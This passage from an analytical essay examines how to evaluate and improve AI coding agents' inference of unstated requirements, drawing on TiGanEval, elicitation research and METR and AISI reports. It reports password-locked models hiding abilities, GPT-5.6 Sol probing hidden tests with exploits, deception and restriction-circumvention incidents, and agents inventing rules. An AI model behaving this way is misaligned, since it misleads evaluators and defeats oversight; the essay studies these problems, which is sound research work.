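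Noise also explains some of the disagreement. According to a study that Liu and Han cite, ten identical runs on SWE-Bench Verified can differ by 2 to 6 points. If a company reports a gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run, that gain may be noise.

Harness effects can still be large with very strong models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% in the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The 29.7-point gap is larger than any between the fully connected harnesses in Zheng and colleagues' table.

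The standard score thus greatly understates what Astra can do with suitable support. But two scores from one model can't show whether the adapted set-up is better in general or just suits Astra. Finding out would require testing at least one more model in both set-ups. What the adaptation does also matters, because a harness that lets a model keep its own notes helps it use an ability it already has, whereas one that supplies hints provides part of the answer.

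### Why more tasks are not enough

It is tempting to deal with all this uncertainty by adding tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show that this often doesn't work. They measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and new harnesses. As the number of tasks grows without limit, reliability approaches

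$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across harnesses, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance of the interaction and $n_a$ is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$, however many tasks there are.

On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a model plus a harness). For ranking the models themselves, it was only 0.15 to 0.84, and an infinite number of tasks would have added at most about 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore help people choose a product without reliably showing which model is better.

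Running a thousand more tasks would give a more precise estimate of the effect of TiGanEval's plan mode, but little evidence about other plan modes. To support a claim about plan modes in general, a study needs to test several different ones.

### An experiment that would isolate planning

The question about planning calls for a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. The first factor is the instruction, which is either full or partial. The second is the plan, which has four levels:

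- **No plan.** The agent works as it normally would.
- **Own plan.** The agent investigates without editing, writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Sham plan.** The agent investigates in the same way, but the harness replaces its plan with a text of the same length that gives no useful guidance.
- **Correct plan.** The agent investigates in the same way, then receives a plan from someone who knows all the true requirements.

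This makes eight conditions. TiGanEval has three of them and lacks, among others, the full instruction with the agent's own plan.

With that condition, one can calculate the effect specific to incomplete instructions, which is the difference between two differences,

$$D = (S_{\text{Partial, own}} - S_{\text{Partial, none}}) - (S_{\text{Full, own}} - S_{\text{Full, none}}),$$

where $S$ is the average Score. If planning raises Score from 50 to 60 with the partial instruction and from 80 to 82 with the full one, then $D = 8$, so 8 of the 10 points are specific to incomplete instructions. One complication is that models close to 100 with the full instruction have no room to improve, which would make $D$ look larger than it should. The experiment therefore needs some tasks that are hard even when the instruction is complete.

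The sham plan could be shuffled project documentation, which would serve the same purpose as the shuffled policy text in Zhang, Xu and Chen's customer-service tests. Comparing the sham with no plan shows what the pause for investigation contributes, and comparing the agent's own plan with the sham shows what the written plan adds. The agent should keep its memory of the investigation in every planning condition, because otherwise the sham would also take away what it had learned.

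Every condition needs the same total budget, including what the agent uses for planning, and the same number of deliveries. Giving each condition the same number of turns is not enough, because turns can vary greatly in length. The comparison also needs a rule for scoring unfinished work. In Arjmandi's study, the time limit stopped 81 runs, of which 22 had already produced a correct solution, so counting all 81 as failures would have penalised slowness. It would be sensible to test both a tight and a generous budget, because planning uses effort that an agent on a tight budget may need for the work itself.

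### How many runs it would take

When two conditions share the same tasks, only the tasks on which their outcomes differ show which is better. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect therefore depends on how often the two conditions disagree. If they disagree on a share $p$ of $n$ paired runs, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

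$$2.8\sqrt{p/n}.$$

If runs with and without a plan mode disagree on 20% of TiGanEval's 64 tasks, with one run of each task, the smallest difference in Success that the comparison can reliably detect is about 16 percentage points. A plan mode that raised Success by 10 points would probably go undetected.

Showing that planning makes no difference takes even more data. A non-significant result isn't enough, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark on exposing software bugs, requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside the margin, not just to include zero. For example, Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, which establishes equivalence within 2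 points. Arjmandi's two comparisons don't establish equivalence even within 5 points.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one that gives the answer they want. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) did this with a margin of 5 points in either direction. Suppose the planning experiment used the same margin for Success, and that planning truly made no difference but the two conditions still disagreed on 20% of runs. An 80% chance of establishing equivalence would then require

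$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 685$$

paired runs. That is about eleven runs of each of the 64 tasks, for every condition and every model. Even this is optimistic, because repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. New tasks would be worth more than extra repeats.

The claim that a scaffold substitutes for an ability also needs an equivalence test between the partial instruction with a plan and the full instruction without one.

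### What the results would mean

The table lists the most informative patterns. "Equal" means that the two conditions pass the equivalence test.

| With the partial instruction | With the full instruction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Own plan beats no plan and the sham | Own plan and no plan are equal | Writing a plan helps the model find unstated requirements |
| Own plan beats no plan | Own plan beats no plan by as much | Planning helps with the work in general |
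| Own plan and sham are equal, and both beat no plan | Any result | The investigation helps, but the written plan doesn't |
| Own plan and no plan are equal, and the correct plan does much better | Correct plan adds little | The model can carry out the right plan but doesn't write it |
| Even the correct plan adds little | No plan already does well | The agent doesn't follow plans, or the change of phase disrupts it |
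| Own plan does worse than no plan | Own plan and no plan are equal | The agent commits itself to an incomplete plan |
| Own plan does worse than no plan | Own plan does worse by as much | The planning phase disrupts the work in general |

Only the pattern in the top row would support the idea that a plan mode makes up for poor inference. To count as a substitute, the plan mode would also have to pass the equivalence test against the full instruction. Liu and colleagues' account predicts instead that the correct plan will succeed where the model's own plan fails.

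Running the experiment with several models would also test the view that planning scaffolds are temporary. That view would be right about this scaffold if weaker models gained from planning and the strongest did equally well with and without it, but wrong if the strongest gained at least as much as the weaker ones. If several different plan modes made no difference to any model's performance, developers would have good reason to look for a remedy elsewhere, and other changes to the harness might still help.

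## Whether the ability is absent or unused, and what to develop next

TiGanEval's plan mode did not raise Success for any of the three models that used it, and Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should build outcome alignment into the next generation of models. The plan-mode result supports that conclusion only if this plan mode was a fair attempt to draw out the ability, better attempts would also fail, and training would succeed.

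The plan mode was a reasonable imitation of a common product design, but it was not a determined effort to get the models' best performance. Liu and colleagues report one pair of prompts and no attempt to revise them after seeing the runs.

The ability is not entirely missing either. On average, the partial instructions state only 0.72 of the five requirements, or about 14%. Kimi-K3 still met 68.8% of all requirements on its first delivery without plan mode, so even if it met every stated requirement, it must also have met at least 64% of the unstated ones. The same calculation gives at least 32% for GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest of the eight frontier models. These models can infer requirements, but not reliably enough to get all five right. It is unclear whether they could do much better with the abilities they already have.

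### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, TiGanEval's advice to treat the owner's messages as evidence is a reasonable prompt, but the full specification is not, because it supplies the capability as the dictionary does.

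Let $E$ be the set of all reasonable prompts and harnesses, $T$ the ones that researchers have tried, and $S(m,e)$ the Score of model $m$ with set-up $e$. Then

$$\max_{e \in T} S(m,e) \le \max_{e \in E} S(m,e).$$

A model's best result so far is a lower bound on what it can do. Trying more set-ups can raise that bound, but it can't prove that nothing better exists. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse with plan mode than without it, so the plan-mode result did not raise its lower bound.

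A failed attempt to elicit an ability is evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger if the attempt would probably have succeeded had the ability been there. Suppose a model initially seems equally likely to have or lack an ability. If an attempt would reveal the ability 60% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 29%. If the attempt would reveal it only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to just 47%. Trying a single plan mode without revising the prompts is probably closer to the 10% case.

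*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless researchers report how they elicited the capability.

### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

To test how well elicitation works, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with known hidden abilities. They fine-tuned each model, training it further on a limited set of examples, to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

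On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of a model's unused ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. In mathematics, demonstrations from one area also recovered ability in the others. One example can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example shows that the model could already program.

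Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no demonstrations. This often worked, but not on tasks where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

These models are an imperfect comparison because fine-tuning may hide an ability only superficially. In a small test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. If a model fails to infer requirements and nobody has deliberately hidden that ability, the ability might be even harder to unlock, or the model might lack it.

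Supervised fine-tuning is still the most widely used way to recover hidden capabilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of elicitation techniques, reported that activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, failed on models with hidden abilities. But in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a different form of steering did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. The earlier failure was therefore specific to one version of steering, and when a plan mode fails to bring out an ability, that failure could also be specific to one version of plan mode.

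Researchers can also look for unused knowledge inside a model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to detect which capabilities a user's request calls for. The probes found information that the models' answers didn't express. But they were right only about 60% of the time on deliberately misleading requests, and the experiments don't show whether models use this information when they act. In 21 audited TiGanEval runs, a violation appeared in the output and the agent made no edit. A similar probe might indicate whether the model's internal states reflected the violation in those runs.

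### How evaluators check for missed ability

Organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities have the same problem, because poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, proposed that evaluators work on a set of development tasks and fix the main causes of failure before they run the test tasks.

METR sorts failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them:

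- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, such as reminding the agent to check its answer before submitting.
- A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble on others.

METR describes these categories as informed guesses, but they are useful for thinking about TiGanEval's audit. The runs that ended in loops or malformed tool calls look spurious. The runs in which a replay displayed a violation and the agent did nothing may be spurious too, since an attentive person without special expertise could have spotted the mistake. The 25 runs in which the agent made up a rule are harder to classify. METR lists guessing instead of looking things up as a tradeoff, and an agent that looked everything up would waste much of its budget.

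METR's guidelines also count ambiguous instructions as a bug in the task when an agent interprets them reasonably and gets a low score for it. This makes sense for measuring dangerous capabilities. But it removes specification gaps from the test, so we learn little from such evaluations about how agents handle unstated requirements.

In a later, more thorough check of harnesses, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5. Neither product was clearly better than METR's scaffolds. The researcher read transcripts of tasks on which the products had done unusually badly, corrected scoring faults, and quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to see whether the original budget had been too small. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noted at step four that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

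*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, is a checklist for such work. It covers baselines, pilot studies and fixing egregious failures, and it tells researchers to report negative results so that others don't repeat them.

A limited token budget can also hide ability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on the model's ability. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. More tokens helped most where agents could check their own work. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

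TiGanEval tested only one budget. A larger budget would probably help more with software requirements, which agents can check by replaying records, than with research requirements. It wouldn't help an agent that stops investigating on its own, as often happened in plan mode.

### A fine-tuning test for unstated requirements

Liu and colleagues trained no models, citing cost. A small training experiment could still do much to show whether the ability is absent or unused.

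A developer could fine-tune a model on a few dozen runs in which an agent discovered unstated requirements by investigating, then test it on tasks that leave out different kinds of requirements. A second copy of the model would train on the same number of successful runs from fully specified tasks. Comparing the two would help show whether the first copy learned to infer requirements or just got better at using the tools.

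If a few dozen runs brought the model close to its Full Score on unfamiliar gaps, the ability was probably there but unused. If the model improved only slowly over thousands of runs, training was probably building the ability. If it improved only on the kinds of gap it had practised, it had learned to find those kinds but not new ones.

The demonstrations would have to include the investigation. If their author already knew that timed-out payments go through, the model might learn to add a duplicate check without opening the logs. The model would also have to be able to imitate the demonstrations well, because Greenblatt and colleagues recovered less performance when a model couldn't.

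Training could still be worthwhile if the ability turned out to be unused, and a small amount might be enough. Developing an absent ability would take many more training tasks and perhaps a larger model.

### Training a model to ask

The most detailed training evidence concerns asking clarifying questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from GitHub issues and trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write questions about them. They call the trained model CLARITI. A simulated user with the original issue answered CLARITI's questions, and a separate coding agent, running Seed OSS 36B with no additional training, received the answers and worked on the issue.

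CLARITI was trained first on 3,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 further issues. The reward was the average of four scores, because rewarding solved issues directly would have meant running the coding agent after every set of questions, which was too expensive. Questions scored higher if they avoided asking for information already in the issue, were specific to the issue, could be answered by the user, and asked for the kinds of information that had mattered most to success in an earlier analysis.

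The table shows the results, with gap closure calculated as for SWE-Clar.

| Who asked the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | 0% |
| CLARITI, after examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 69% |
| CLARITI, fully trained | 36.8% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | 100% |

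CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three issues out of 250, so the two are effectively tied. But CLARITI is a small model and asked 41% fewer questions. Most of its gain came from reinforcement learning. The main comparison leaves out Qwen3 8B before any training, so it is hard to tell how much of the final ability the model already had.

Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions clutter the prompt and make the coding agent perform worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano reached 29.6% with questions that were no more answerable than those from the version without the reward.

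The training and test issues came from different code repositories, so the gain carried over to new projects, but it has not been shown to extend to new kinds of gap. CLARITI learned only to ask questions, and its reward counted a question as answerable only if the original issue contained the answer. In the checkout example, that reward would discourage asking whether timed-out payments go through, since the owner doesn't know, and nothing in the training would teach the model to look in the logs instead. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found CLARITI less reliable than GPT-5 when noticing a gap required a deep understanding of the code.

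Liu and colleagues identify a similar limit in two other settings. In DiscoverLLM, the user's wishes take shape during the conversation. In ColBench, which comes from the work on the training method SWEET-RL, the agent revises its work after feedback. By their comparison, neither project contains the evidence needed to determine what is missing. A model trained in these settings would practise learning from a user, which is useful but is not the ability TiGanEval tests.

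### Turning specified tasks into training tasks

Training a model to infer requirements from a project would take many tasks in which the project contains evidence of a rule but doesn't state it. TiGanTrans, the pipeline behind TiGanEval, can produce such tasks with four AI agents.

Suppose the original task requires a checkout to charge each order exactly once. The Planner turns the specification into requirements that a program can check. It then invents an owner who knows only some of these requirements and may be wrong about causes, for example by thinking that a timeout means the payment failed. For every requirement the owner leaves out, the Planner must name a file, record or experiment that would reveal it.

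The Builder first writes a complete solution, then deletes every statement of the design from the project but leaves the evidence, which here would be the request logs. The starting code follows the owner's mistaken idea. The Builder also writes a version that does exactly what the owner asked, and this version must fail.

Next, the Auditor checks the task without being able to edit it. It looks for files that reveal a requirement, and it writes its own solution from the full specification to confirm that the specification is sufficient. Finally, the Calibrator has agents attempt the task with full and partial instructions, reads their runs, and decides whether each failure was caused by the agent or by a defect in the task. The human review that follows accounts for most of the cost, though Liu and colleagues expect that frontier agents may eventually take it over.

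The pipeline could supply plenty of tasks, but reinforcement learning on them might yield too few successes to reward, as Greenblatt and colleagues found. On TiGanEval's research tasks, four of the eight frontier models never met all five requirements on their first delivery when given a partial instruction. Rewarding each requirement separately would let these models learn from partial successes.

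A model might also learn to find the hidden checks instead of the requirements. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR estimated that Sol could complete software tasks about 11 hours long half the time if such runs counted as failures, and tasks more than 270 hours long if they counted as successes. It considered neither figure robust. TiGanTrans's Calibrator rejects solutions that exploit the checks while it is building a task, but solutions would need the same scrutiny throughout training.

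### Whether general progress is enough

Special training may be unnecessary if models get better at inference as they improve generally. In that case, models that do equally well with the full specification should do about equally well with the partial one. TiGanEval gives only limited support for this. Six of the eight frontier models have Full Scores between 91.9 and 94.4, but their Partial Scores range from 50.6 to 69.4, a spread far larger than the run-to-run variation.

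Across all eight models, the two scores correlate at about 0.78. Without Luna, which is weakest on both, the correlation falls to about 0.60. With so few models these figures are rough, but they suggest that general ability helps and that something else matters too. The three lowest Partial Scores all belong to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, although GPT-5.6-Terra's Full Score is almost the same as Kimi-K3's. Perhaps OpenAI trained its models to stay closer to the instruction, but TiGanEval can't show whether this is why.

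AISI found that newer models scored higher on average than their predecessors but did worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

GPT-6 Astra's results on SWE-Clar and FeatureLoop don't settle the question, because neither benchmark mainly tests inference from the project. Running TiGanEval with Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would test this much more directly. If their Partial Scores came close to their Full Scores, ordinary development would have solved most of the problem, with or without training aimed at it.

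Senior SWE-Bench, which Liu and colleagues also describe, would be a useful second test. Its instructions always state a correct goal but leave out practices and constraints that an agent can learn from the code. A strong result would therefore suggest that a model could find something like Jinja's changelog rule for itself, but it would not show that the model could correct an owner with a mistaken idea about timeouts.

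### Where to put the effort

It makes sense to try improving the harness alone first, because it takes the least work. For example, a developer could put the advice to treat messages as evidence back into TiGanEval's execution prompt, or make the agent replay the records again after editing. Such changes take days and work with existing models. They are also further attempts to elicit the ability, so if several good ones failed, there would be more reason to think the ability is absent. Their weakness is that some model or person still has to make each new inference.

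Another option is to train parts of the model and harness together. CLARITI is a modest example, since it added a small trained model to the harness and left the coding model unchanged. A developer could try something similar for TiGanTrans tasks by training a small model to read a project's records and list the requirements it finds. The list might help an agent that never looks in the right place, but an agent that ignores a violation in its own output could ignore the list too.

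A developer could also train the coding model inside a plan mode and reward only the finished work. The model would then lose the reward if it stopped investigating too early. However, it might learn habits that suit only one harness. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex on fully automated tasks, the model often ended by offering to commit its changes, even though no user was present. Training across several harnesses would make such habits less likely.

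Training the model to infer requirements in any harness could help most, because users would need no special scaffold. It is also the most expensive option, and no one has shown that the skill transfers to new kinds of gap. The fine-tuning test described above would be a sensible pilot. If the gains appeared on unfamiliar gaps, Liu and colleagues' recommendation would look much better supported, and a developer would have good reason to pay for larger-scale training.

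### Changes nobody asked for

The main objection to stronger inference is that an agent may act on requirements that don't exist. In TiGanEval's audit, agents most often failed by making up a rule when the project documented a different one. The agents that did this had been told to look beyond the instruction.

Even when an agent reasonably guesses a later requirement, it may be too early to act on the guess. In FeatureLoop, fewer than half of the groups of requirements hinted at in earlier requests were clear and safe enough to build in advance.

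METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a more serious reason for caution. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including a higher rate of attempts to deceive or circumvent restrictions. Such attempts differ from adding an unwanted feature, but a model that overestimates what its task permits could do both. None of this evidence shows how often coding agents make unrequested changes in ordinary use, or whether training them to infer requirements would make such changes more common.

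TiGanEval can't measure the harm from unnecessary changes, because its Score depends only on the five requirements. An agent could also rewrite an unrelated module and get the same Score, as long as those five were still met. Every task also leaves out at least three requirements, so a model trained only on such tasks could learn to assume that every request is incomplete. Many real instructions are complete, as the SWE-chat sample showed, so a good training set would also include complete instructions and checks that penalise unnecessary changes.

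### What plan review is still for

Some inferred changes are safe to make without asking, while others need approval. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that a requirement is real. Let $B$ be the loss from leaving out a real requirement, $H$ the harm from acting on a false one, and $c$ the cost of showing the proposed change to someone who can judge it. The agent's options then have these expected costs:

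| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Make the change without asking | $(1-q)H$ |
| Leave it out | $qB$ |
| Put it in a plan for review | $c$ |

For example, one hidden requirement in Marek's task was to delete records that he might have wanted to keep for an audit. Suppose an agent assigns this requirement a probability of 70%, and that $B = 10$, $H = 40$ and $c = 1$. The expected loss is 12 for deleting the records without asking, 7 for leaving them in place, and 1 for asking Marek to review the change. If a better model raises the probability to 95%, deleting without asking still has an expected loss of 2. Review remains worthwhile because wrongly deleting an audit record is so harmful.

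Having a reviewer check the plan is useful even if plan mode doesn't make the model better at inference. The reviewer knows what they will accept, which the model can't infer with certainty, and has the authority to refuse. TiGanEval's plan mode had no reviewer, so its failure to raise Success isn't evidence against using plan mode for review.

Better inference would probably give the reviewer more to decide, because more of the plan would be things they never requested. A useful plan would list those changes separately from the requested ones, with the evidence for each. The shop's owner could then see that the agent intends to check for an existing charge before retrying a payment, because most timed-out payments in the log had gone through. They could consider that one unfamiliar item instead of approving a long plan out of habit.
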